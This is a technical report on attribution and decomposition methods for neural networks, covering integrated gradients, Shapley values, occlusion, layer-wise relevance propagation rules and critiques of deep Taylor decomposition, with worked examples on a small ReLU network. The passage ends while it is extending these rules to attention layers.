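# Decomposing a neural network's internal features and testing the result against attribution methods

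## What is decomposed, and the attribution methods used for comparison

Attribution explains a single output of a neural network by scoring the inputs, or the network's internal parts, according to how much each contributed to that output. In explainable AI, the field it comes from, researchers usually score the inputs, for instance to find which pixels of a photograph led an image classifier to the label "basketball". Decomposition methods split the activity of a layer inside the network into parts, assign each part a share of the output, and often trace that share back to the inputs. This takes more work and more choices than scoring the inputs alone, so anyone who proposes a decomposition has to compare it with the simpler methods.

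### Layers, activations and the residual stream

In the simplest kind of neural network, each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result. This function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, one for each neuron. The network's final raw scores, before they are converted into probabilities, are called logits, and there is one for each possible answer, such as an image class or a next word. An attribution explains one number, usually a logit. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) interprets a logit as the evidence for or against a class.

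A unit is a part the architecture already has, such as a neuron. A component is any part into which an analyst splits activations or weights, whether or not it is also a unit. It can be a single neuron or a direction in activation space that involves hundreds of neurons.

Most large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each as a vector. Every layer then adds to the vector at each position. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, works on one position at a time. The running total is called the residual stream, so the final vector at a position is the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs added. The logit of a candidate next token is the inner product of this final vector, after normalisation, with a direction specific to that candidate. If the analyst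 holds the normalisation at its observed scale, each head or MLP directly contributes ⟨c, d⟩ to the logit, where c is its output vector and d is the rescaled direction. Interpretability researchers call this direct logit attribution, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses it as the starting point for tracing credit further back.

These contributions can be positive or negative, and they largely cancel. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) writes the logit, excluding the initial embeddings' share, as an exact sum over feed-forward neurons and attention channels. Across eighteen language models, the contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. The number of parts that "matter" to a prediction is between three thousand and two hundred thousand when measured against the sum of absolute contributions,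 but only dozens when measured against the net. Some of that reduction is arithmetic, since a few large positive terms soon add up to the net when so much else cancels.

Such accounts need to be tested by experiment. A removal test deletes inputs in the order of their scores and records how quickly the output falls. An intervention test changes an activation inside the network, for instance by setting it to zero or to its value on another input (activation patching), and compares the change in output with the score. In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, Oskin kept eight parts at a position and set every other neuron and attention channel there to zero. The model still produced the same token, while eight parts picked at random never sufficed in 115 predictions. This result is better evidence than the count that a small set of parts is enough. But a part with a large contribution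 does not necessarily have a large effect on the task. On a name-completion task, Chen and colleagues found that units in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, including control prompts without the task.

### Three questions

An analyst can ask which inputs mattered, which internal parts mattered, or which inputs acted through which parts. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the name feature attribution for scores on inputs and component attribution for scores on internal parts, and argue that both rest on the same few techniques, such as perturbing something or taking a gradient. ("Feature" there means an input. In work on the inside of networks it usually means a meaningful direction or learned variable, and it has that sense from here on.)

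Answering the joint question requires a table of scores instead of a list. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) gives a basketball example. An ordinary heat map marks the pixels that count towards the label but doesn't show why each one counts. The paper's joint scores separate that map into four, for the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball.

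### Reference values and conservation

A contribution is a difference from some other case, which the analyst has to choose. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) compare this to assigning blame, where one implicitly imagines the cause away. They represent absence with a neutral input, such as a black image or a zero vector in place of a word, and call it the baseline. Machine learning researchers also use "baseline" for an older or simpler method that they compare with a new one. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the word both ways in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Following Chormai and colleagues, this report from here on uses *reference value* for the neutral value that stands for an absent input or activation, and *baseline* for a method used for comparison.

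The choice of reference value determines what an attribution explains. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, discuss a model that refuses a loan. If the reference applicant has the same age as the real one, age receives no score, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. Zero is a convenient reference but not always a neutral one, because a black pixel, whose value is zero, can be informative.

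Let f be the function from inputs to the chosen output, x the actual input and x′ the reference input. An attribution satisfies conservation, also called completeness or efficiency, if its scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). When f(x′) is zero, the scores add up to f(x), so one can read each score as a share of the output.

### Four methods for scoring inputs

Gradient times input multiplies each input by the slope of the output at that input:

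xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear model, gradient times input is the coefficient times the input value, and for a deep network it takes one backward pass to compute. It fails where the function has flattened out. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the score at x = 2 is zero because the slope there is zero.

Integrated gradients, the method they propose instead, averages the slope along the straight line from the reference input to the actual one:

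(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the flattened example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 2 · ½ = 1, the full change in output. Conservation holds in general by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The method needs about 20 to 300 gradient evaluations instead of one.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the output when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and all others have their reference values. With n inputs, the score of input i is

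Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. Put as a procedure: switch the inputs one at a time from reference to actual value, note the change in output at each switch, and average over all possible orders. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey put out of reach beyond about twenty inputs, so practical versions sample. There are also rival definitions of absence. One common variant replaces v(S) with the average output over data that agree with x on S. Sundararajan and Najmi tried it on a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten variables, and the other seven received scores as well. The version with a reference input gave those seven zero.

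Single-input removal, or occlusion, is the simplest of the four. It replaces one input with its reference value and records how far the output falls:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ)

*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) puts removing inputs one at a time in the same family as Shapley values, since both methods remove inputs but summarise the results differently. For n inputs, removing them one at a time takes n + 1 evaluations of the model, and the resulting attributions do not generally sum to its output.

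### A small network worked through

Take two inputs, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, two hidden units and one output, with no bias terms (constants added inside a layer):

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 2

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 4

y = 2h₁ + h₂ = 8

Both inputs have a reference value of zero, which gives an output of zero, so scores that conserve the output must add up to 8.

At this input both hidden units are active, and the network reduces to y = 2(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁ − x₂. The gradient is (3, −1), and multiplying it by the inputs gives (9, −1). Integrated gradients follows the points (3α, α). Both units stay active along that line, so the gradient is constant and the result is again (9, −1). *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves that the two methods give the same result, for a zero reference, whenever scaling the input by a positive factor scales the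 output by the same factor, as in any ReLU network without biases.

Shapley values require the network's output for two more inputs. The output is 9 for (3, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), where x₁ − x₂ is −1 and the ReLU turns it into zero. If x₁ comes first, it adds 9 and x₂ then adds −1. If x₂ comes first, it adds 1 and x₁ then adds 7. The averages are 8 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Single-input removal uses the same outputs. Removing x₁ lowers the output from 8 to 1, and removing x₂ raises it from 8 to 9, so x₁ scores 7 and x₂ scores −1.

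| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Shapley values | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Single-input removal | 7 | −1 | 6 |

All of these rows are correct, and they differ because the effect of x₂ on h₁ depends on whether x₁ is present. When x₁ is present, adding x₂ lowers h₁ from 3 to 2, which reduces the output by 2, while h₂ adds 1, for a net effect of −1. When x₁ is absent, h₁ is already at zero, so adding x₂ only contributes the +1 from h₂. Integrated gradients follows a straight line that never enters the region where h₁ is off. Shapley values average the two cases, so the −1 and +1 cancel and x₂ scores 0 even though it affects the output. Removal measures the effect of each input when it is added last, so its two scores come from different orders and need not add up to 8.

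Sundararajan and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement with min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients gives the whole output to x₁, while Shapley values give each input one half. Although they were proposing integrated gradients, they conceded that a preference for either method is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a reference, a path and a notion of absence. Conservation cannot determine which attribution is right, since (9, −1) and (8, 0) both sum to the required 8, as would (4, 4).

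Biases make the two gradient methods give different scores. Change the first unit to ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) and the output drops to 6. The slopes at the input don't change, so gradient times input still gives (9, −1), which overshoots by 2. Integrated gradients gives (6, 0), because the altered unit is active over only half the line from the baseline to the input. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) corrects the gradient-times-input total by also scoring the biases, here −2. Gradient times input can be complete for a nonlinear model, since its scores for the original small network add up exactly. The survey by Sarpong and Commey is therefore too strict in listing the method as complete only for linear models.

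### Which inputs acted through which hidden units

The output is 2h₁ + h₂, so one can apply gradient times input to each term separately. For example, the entry for x₁ through h₁ is the weight 2 times the slope 1 times the input 3.

| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through h₁ | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Through h₂ | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum | 9 | −1 | 8 |

This is the simplest case of a decomposed explanation. The column sums are the earlier input scores, and the row sums are the scores of the hidden units. The table also shows that the second input's score of −1 combines an effect of −2 through one unit and +1 through the other. The row sums are easy to test by intervention, since setting either hidden unit to zero lowers the output from 8 to 4. All four methods give (4, 4) for the hidden units because the output is linear in them. The difference between (9, −1) and (8, 0) comes only from the step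 from inputs to hidden units, where Shapley values would give 5 and −1 through h₁ but the same 3 and 1 through h₂.

For deeper networks, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, generalised the table by applying the chain rule inside integrated gradients. The share of input i that passes through hidden unit h, which they call conductance, is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h) · (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα,

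with both slopes taken along the line from x′ to x. Over any single hidden layer these shares add up to f(x) − f(x′). They tried it on an image classifier of the time, removing its filters (groups of neurons that detect one pattern across the image) one by one on 100 images. The drop in output correlated at 0.79 with conductance and at 0.92 with gradient times activation, a simpler score that conserves nothing. They had expected this, since removing one filter at a time is itself close to measuring a gradient. When they used the scores to choose five filters for a new classifier, the order reversed: conductance led to 69 percent accuracy over four tasks and gradient times activation to 57. A test can favour the method it most resembles.

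Chormai and colleagues describe a two-step way to build the joint table that does not depend on a particular attribution method. The first step attributes the output y to the components, giving each component k a score Rₖ. The second attributes each Rₖ to the inputs, giving a score Rₚₖ for input p through component k. If the scores from each step add up to the quantity being attributed, the table's entries add up to y. Under further conditions on the model and the method, the entries for each input also add up to its ordinary score, as they do in the small network. The two steps work with integrated gradients, Shapley values, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backward through the network one layer at a time.

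## Passing relevance backward with propagation rules and Taylor expansions

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the neurons one layer down, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below it, and continues down to the inputs. Each neuron's share is called its relevance. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP is fast because it takes only one forward pass and one modified backward pass. On the image classifier VGG-16, Samek and colleagues produced 204 explanations a second with LRP, 5.8 with integrated gradients and 2.4 with occlusion.

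### The procedure

The analyst runs the network forward, stores every activation, and picks the number to explain. This number is usually the logit of the predicted class, but it can be the difference between two logits if the analyst wants to explain why one class scored higher than another. The chosen number becomes the relevance of the output.

Going backward, each neuron k splits its relevance Rₖ into one message for each neuron j that feeds it, and the relevance of neuron j is the sum of the messages that reach it. If the messages each neuron sends add up to its relevance, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer and the input scores satisfy conservation.

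Bach and colleagues define LRP by these constraints rather than by a formula, and they note that the constraints leave the relevance scores largely undetermined. One of their examples divides a linear classifier's output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each input's term. The scores sum to the output, but they all have the same sign, even for inputs that counted against the class. The distribution of relevance therefore depends almost entirely on the propagation rule, the formula for the messages.

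### Four propagation rules

Write zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ for the contribution of neuron j to neuron k, which is the activation of j times the weight between them, and zₖ for the sum of these contributions over all j. The 0 rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

The small network from the previous section has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 2, h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 4 and y = 2h₁ + h₂ = 8 at the input (3, 1). Each hidden unit contributes 4 to the output, so each has a relevance of 4. x₁ and x₂ contribute 3 and −1 to h₁, which sum to 2, so x₁ receives 3/2 of h₁'s relevance, or 6, and x₂ receives −1/2 of it, or −2. They contribute 3 and 1 to h₂, which sum to 4, so h₂'s relevance splits into 3 and 1. The totals are 9 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, the same as gradient times input.

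The match holds for any ReLU network, provided zₖ includes the neuron's bias. If Rₖ is the activation aₖ times some factor cₖ, then on an active neuron zₖ equals aₖ and cancels, which leaves Rⱼ = aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖcₖ, the chain rule for gradients. Samek and colleagues include the bias in their formula, while Bach and colleagues first write the rule without it. For the variant of the network with a bias in h₁, including the bias reproduces the earlier scores of (9, −1) for the inputs and −2 for the bias. Leaving it out gives (6, 0), which conserves the output of 6 but is no longer gradient times input. Anyone who reports "LRP-0" should therefore state which version they ran.

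The 0 rule reproduces the gradient, including its noise. Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 consecutive video frames of a weightlifter and found that the gradient of the "barbell" logit fluctuated far more than the logit did. Researchers call this gradient shattering, and it gets worse with depth. The rule is also unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the shares then become very large.

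The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the sign of zₖ:

Rⱼ = Σₖ zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

The ε term prevents division by zero and shrinks the messages from neurons whose total input is weak, but some relevance disappears. In the hidden layer of the small network, setting ε to 1, which is far larger than values used in practice, gives (6.4, −0.5), which sums to 5.9 instead of 8. Analysts use the 0 and epsilon rules mostly in the fully connected layers near the output, where the network separates one class from another.

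The gamma rule favours positive contributions without discarding the negative ones. For activations that are zero or positive, with zⱼₖ⁺ as the positive part of zⱼₖ, it reads

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ + γzⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ(zᵢₖ + γzᵢₖ⁺) · Rₖ

where i runs over all the neurons that feed k. At γ = 1 the contributions to h₁ become 6 and −1, so its relevance of 4 splits into 4.8 and −0.8. Both contributions to h₂ double, which leaves its split unchanged, and the totals are (7.8, 0.2). Samek and colleagues recommend the rule for the lower convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters all over an image), because the extra positive weight keeps the denominator away from zero and smooths the result.

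The alpha-beta rule treats the positive and negative contributions separately:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (α · zⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢzᵢₖ⁺ − β · zⱼₖ⁻ / Σᵢzᵢₖ⁻) · Rₖ, with α − β = 1

The αβ rule is also usually applied to convolutional layers. With α = 1 and β = 0, it keeps only positive contributions, so all of h₁'s relevance goes to x₁ and the totals are (7, 1). The gamma rule approaches the same result as γ grows. With α = 2 and β = 1, h₁ sends 8 to x₁ and −4 to x₂. But h₂ has no negative contributions for the β term to divide. If the software sets that term to zero, h₂ passes on 8 instead of 4, and relevance is not conserved. Some papers write the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so that β is negative.

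The scores (9, −1), (7.8, 0.2) and (7, 1) all add up to 8, but the score for x₂ changes from negative to positive at γ = 2/3. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation of a software package, lists a default γ of 0.25, which would give x₂ a score of about −0.45. Raising γ to 1 would turn this evidence against the output into weak evidence for it. Removing x₂ raises the output, so the negative sign is correct for that intervention. When the output is positive, the positive-only rule cannot show any evidence against it.

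### From a Taylor expansion to a rule

The rules so far are recipes. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by its value and slopes there, and researchers have tried to derive the rules from it. Bach and colleagues first considered expanding the whole network:

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ), where f(x̃) = 0

The point x̃, called a root point, serves as a reference value, but the analyst chooses a new one for each input, preferably close to that input. In a deep network, such a point is slow to find and may be an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but produces a very different output. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, tried the nearest root point on a network that detects one handwritten digit beside another, and the pixel scores left a large fraction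 of the output unaccounted for.

Their alternative, deep Taylor decomposition, expands the relevance of one neuron at a time, as a function of the layer just below it. In the small network it begins with the output, 2h₁ + h₂. Hidden activations cannot be negative, so the only root is h₁ = h₂ = 0, and the expansion assigns 2h₁ = 4 to the first unit and h₂ = 4 to the second. The next step is to write the relevance of h₁ in terms of the inputs:

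R(x₁, x₂) = 2 · max(0, x₁ − x₂)

This reaches zero on the line x₁ = x₂, so the analyst picks a root (x̃₁, x̃₂) on that line. On the active side the slopes are 2 and −2, and the first-order terms are

2(x₁ − x̃₁) for x₁ and −2(x₂ − x̃₂) for x₂

The two relevance scores add up to 4 for every root on the line, but the split depends on which root the analyst picks. The root (0, 0) gives 6 and −2, matching the 0 rule, and the root (1, 1) gives 4 and 0, matching the positive-only rule.

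In general, the analyst walks from the actual activations in some direction v until the relevance of neuron k reaches zero. Substituting that root into the first-order terms gives

Rⱼ = Σₖ (vⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢvᵢwᵢₖ) · Rₖ

where v can differ for each neuron k. Walking straight towards the origin gives the 0 rule. Reducing only the inputs with positive weights gives the positive-only rule, which Montavon and colleagues call the z⁺ rule. Walking along the weights themselves leads to the nearest root and gives the w² rule, which shares relevance in proportion to squared weights. For pixels, which have a smallest and a largest possible value, they walk towards the corner of the permitted range that lowers the neuron most, and call the result the zᴮ rule.

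| Rule | Root for h₁ | Root for h₂ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 9 | −1 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0) | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Positive only (z⁺) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 7 | 1 |
| zᴮ, inputs from 0 to 4 | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | 5 | 3 |
| w² | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | 4 | 4 |

The relevance of x₂ changes sign because the two roots give different reference values. The actual input has a higher x₂ than (0, 0), which lowers h₁, so x₂ gets negative relevance. The input has a lower x₂ than (2, 2), which raises h₁, so x₂ gets positive relevance. Neither comparison is wrong, but a heat map does not show which root was used.

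Montavon and colleagues choose among these rules by the values a layer can receive: w² for any real number, zᴮ for pixels, and z⁺ for ReLU activations. They prove that in a network with one hidden layer, all three rules conserve the output and never produce a negative score, provided that the neurons are ReLUs, the root lies within the permitted range, and no bias is positive. The last condition is needed because a neuron with a positive bias can stay active when all its inputs are zero. Networks trained in the ordinary way do have positive biases, and for those they treat the bias as an extra neuron that absorbs some of the relevance.

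Deeper networks need one more assumption. If x₁ and x₂ were hidden neurons with another layer beneath them, the analyst would need the relevance of x₁ as a function of that lower layer to continue. Montavon and colleagues treat a neuron's relevance as its activation times a positive factor, which they hold constant on the grounds that it depends only weakly on the activations. Relevance then has the same form as a ReLU neuron's output, so the same rules apply again.

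In the small network, the factor is not very constant. Under the positive-only rule, the relevance of x₁ is 3x₁ − 2x₂ as long as x₁ exceeds x₂, which gives 7 at the actual input, (3, 1). Deep Taylor decomposition replaces this with (7/3)x₁, which also gives 7 there but doesn't depend on x₂. At (1, 1), the exact relevance is 1 and the approximation gives 7/3. Montavon and colleagues also tried training a small extra model to predict relevance from the layer below instead. On a digit detector with two hidden layers, its heat maps were about as good as those from the constant factor, which is mild evidence that the approximation does little harm in shallow networks.

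### Objections to the root points

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue that the method breaks the conditions of the theorem it relies on. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input. A first-order expansion is exact if the root lies in the same region as the input. Outside that region the slopes can be different, and nothing bounds the error. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region. A root for any layer must still lie where the rest of the network above it has the same slopes as at the actual input. This undercuts the reason for going layer by layer, which was to make good roots easier to find.

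They checked whether the usual rules obey this condition, using a random, untrained network with three layers of ten neurons and 1,000 inputs. For every rule tested, some roots had a different gradient from the input, so they lay in other regions. Some roots even produced the same output as the input being explained. One such network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how wrong the scores are in a trained model.

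Their other two results concern how the roots behave when the activations change slightly. If the roots stay where they are, the final scores take the form

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This is gradient times input measured from the root, plus whatever relevance remains at the root, so the long derivation arrives at a method that was already available. If the roots move with the activations, their rate of movement enters the relevance of the next layer down. Nothing in the theory limits that rate, and Sixt and Landgraf conclude that an analyst could justify any explanation by choosing suitable roots.

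For example, the −2x₂ in 3x₁ − 2x₂ comes from a moving root. Under the positive-only rule, the root for h₁ is (x₂, x₂), which shifts whenever x₂ does. Holding the factor constant removes the term and makes the scores definite, but they then no longer result from applying Taylor's theorem repeatedly.

Sixt and Landgraf also object to the condition on biases. With a bias of −1, a neuron's output and slope are both zero at the origin, so the origin lies outside the input's region and can't serve as the root. This objection seems less damaging, because Montavon and colleagues expand at the nearest root on the line from the input to the origin, which is on the edge of the active region, rather than at the origin itself. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) at the input (3, 1), that root is (1.5, 0.5), and the first-order terms of 1.5 and −0.5 add up to the activation of 1.

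Smooth activation functions would not help much. They would allow roots anywhere, but Sixt and Landgraf show that each layer would then add another order of derivative, up to the nth order in an n-layer network.

### Maps that ignore the class

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found that LRP produced almost identical heat maps for different classes in the same image. They tested three pretrained image classifiers, using the zᴮ rule in the first layer and the positive-only rule everywhere else. For each image, they explained the three most probable classes and then ten random classes together. In a photograph of zebras and elephants, the maps for "zebra" and "elephant" each marked both animals.

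Their one proof shows that, under the assumptions of deep Taylor decomposition, including the missing higher-order terms leads to the same rules, so omitting those terms is not the problem. They also reject the premise that a neuron's relevance equals its activation, which they say holds only in the last layer. For deep networks, however, Montavon and colleagues assume only that relevance is activation times a roughly constant factor, so the criticism applies to the one-layer version of the theory.

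Gu and colleagues say the maps are identical because relevance can only reach neurons that were active in the forward pass, and these are the same whichever class the analyst explains. This can't be the whole reason. Give the small network a second output, y′ = −2h₁ + 3h₂, which also equals 8 at (3, 1). Both hidden units are active for both outputs, yet the 0 rule gives (9, −1) for y and (3, 5) for y′, which are easy to tell apart. The positive-only rule gives (7, 1) and (6, 2), which are more similar.

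The restriction to positive shares accounts for the difference. Under the positive-only rule, h₁ sends all its relevance to x₁, and h₂ sends three quarters to x₁ and one quarter to x₂. The layers above can divide a relevance of 8 between the two hidden units in any way, and the result will still lie between (8, 0) and (6, 2). Each further layer of this kind averages again and narrows the range. Sixt and Landgraf recount a general form of this result, which they published with a colleague in 2020: the matrices that carry relevance down under such rules have no negative entries, and their product quickly approaches a matrix of rank one. Every class then produces the same map up to scale, and the usual normalisation removes the scale, so randomising the last layer's weights leaves the map unchanged.

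A test on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple solids supports this. An earlier benchmark had found that positive-only maps for such a network marked the right object particularly well, which seemed to contradict the 2020 result. Sixt and Landgraf trained a comparable network to 93.47 percent accuracy and compared 1,000 maps. Explaining a wrong answer instead of the right one left the map visually unchanged, so a map can mark the correct object without depending on the answer it is supposed to explain. Changing the question did change the map, because the question enters the network early enough to affect which activations are strong.

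To address this, Gu and colleagues subtract a second map, made for a virtual opposite class such as "not zebra", and keep the positive values. On the zebra and elephant pictures, the subtraction separated the animals. They also covered the highest-scoring patch of each image and measured the fall in the class score. On AlexNet, an older classifier, the average fall rose from 0.162 with plain LRP to 0.209 with the better of their two versions. On VGG-16 the gain was smaller, from 0.371 to 0.391. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, reached 0.448 on VGG-16 even though they had described it as insensitive to class, so the covering test evidently measures something other than sensitivity to class.

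### How much of the theory survives

For a single ReLU neuron, the derivation is sound. Expanding around any root on the edge of the neuron's active region divides its activation exactly, and the root is the reference point with which the rule compares the actual input. The proofs of conservation also hold, because the shares in each rule add up to one whether or not they come from a Taylor expansion. But the derivation fails for a deep network, where the composed rules are not a valid expansion of the network's output. Deep Taylor decomposition gives no good reason to prefer one rule over another or to trust the resulting scores.

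There is another way to describe the rules that does without root points. Samek and colleagues write the gamma rule as a modified chain rule. If every relevance is an activation times a factor c, the factors obey

cⱼ = Σₖ (wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) · [aₖ / Σᵢaᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺)] · cₖ

with the bias counted among the terms of the sum. At γ = 0 the bracket equals 1 for an active neuron and this is the ordinary gradient. Larger values give a smoother gradient with a bias towards positive weights. The description is accurate, but it doesn't establish that the smoothed gradient is a better explanation.

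Defenders of LRP therefore appeal to tests. Samek and colleagues removed pixels in the order each method ranked them and measured how fast the class score fell. On both VGG-16 and ResNet-50 (a deeper classifier), LRP, integrated gradients and occlusion all did far better than a random order. The score fell fastest at first under integrated gradients, then levelled off. In one example, most of the score was gone after a tenth of the pixels had been removed, though the picture of a dog looked almost intact. Samek and colleagues interpreted this as the method having built an adversarial example. The score fell more steadily under LRP, which did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. These results are evidence for the particular rules and networks they tried, but they do not answer the complaint about classes, since a map of the main object in the picture would do well whether or not it depended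 on the class.

### Choosing rules for a network

Early work applied one rule to the whole network. By 2019, researchers usually combined several. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) were the first to measure such a composite, in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*. Their composite uses the epsilon rule with a small ε in the fully connected layers, the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 or 2 in the convolutional layers, and at the input either zᴮ or a flat rule that spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs. This lets the fully connected layers pass down negative relevance and distinguish between classes, while the alpha-beta rule limits gradient shattering in the convolutional layers.

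The measure was the fraction of positive relevance inside a hand-drawn box around the object, divided by the fraction of the image that the box covered. Relevance spread evenly over the whole image scores 1.

| Rules | PASCAL VOC images, CaffeNet | ImageNet images, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at input | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| 0 rule in every layer | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Positive only in every layer | 1.49 | 1.61 |

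The 0 rule did worse on VGG-16, the deeper network, and the positive-only rule did worse on PASCAL VOC, where one image often contains objects of several classes. Both results fit the rules' known weaknesses. The composite's advantage comes largely from small objects. Without the correction for size, the composite scored 0.714 on ImageNet, barely above guided backpropagation's 0.710.

These numbers measure whether relevance falls on the object, not whether the explanation is faithful to the network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues assume that the network relies on the object. They checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings, and covering the object lowered the class score more. But that result is an average over a dataset. If the network relied on the background in a particular image, a faithful explanation would lose points. Sixt and Landgraf add that the composite only partly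 removes the insensitivity to class. The convolutional layers still produce a fixed pattern, which the upper layers can only strengthen or weaken in each cell of a coarse grid, such as eight by eight.

The composite also leaves much to the user's judgement. Montavon and colleagues had already noticed that α = 2 suited one image classifier but gave maps that were too sparse on another and produced large amounts of negative relevance on handwritten digits. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 overview of LRP that advises users to inspect the layers of their network and ask the human which explanation is easiest to understand. An explanation that people find easy to understand need not be faithful to the network, and Sixt and Landgraf reasonably object that this advice leaves the user free to pick any rule.

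In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) instead chose among methods by measuring their faithfulness. They studied transformers that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. For each method, they altered the genes in order of relevance, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up, and recorded the logit of the predicted class. The score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, so higher is better. Two of the models are built on the language models Pythia-410M and Gemma2-2B and take the genes as text. The third, scGPT, takes expression values directly. The next section explains AH and AttnLRP, two ways of extending LRP to attention.

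| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with AH rule | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP with AttnLRP rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

They then used the same test to choose the combination of rules for each architecture. They chose the AH rule for Gemma2-2B and AttnLRP for the other two models. They kept the epsilon rule for the two text-based models and dropped it for scGPT.

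Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do not mention using separate data to make the choice, so the winning scores are probably somewhat too high. But the choice can't explain the main result, because both versions of LRP beat every other method they tried on each model. On Pythia-410M, the weaker version beat integrated gradients only narrowly, 1.198 to 1.160. For a different task, predicting how cells respond to a change in one gene, they tested the scores with rankings from independent sets of cells. Swapping AttnLRP for the AH rule in one part of the model used for this task barely changed the ranking of genes, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 for two ways of computing the scores.

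## Relevance rules for attention, normalisation and gates

The rules in the previous section assume that a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but transformers also contain layers that do not. An attention head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, a normalisation layer divides its input by a number computed from that input, and the MLPs of many recent language models multiply the outputs of two branches. In these layers, gradient times input no longer adds up to the output.

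### Products and the half rule

If y = ab with a = 3 and b = 4, the output is 12. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives a score of 3 · 4 = 12 for a and 4 · 3 = 12 for b. These scores total 24, twice the output. Halving them gives 6 and 6, which sum to the output, as conservation requires. Shapley values with a reference of zero are also 6 and 6, because whichever factor is added second contributes the whole 12.

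*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that gradient times input counts a product of N factors N times, so each factor should receive 1/N of the relevance. The paper applies this to the matrix products in attention, where some earlier versions of LRP doubled the relevance by applying the epsilon rule to each factor separately.

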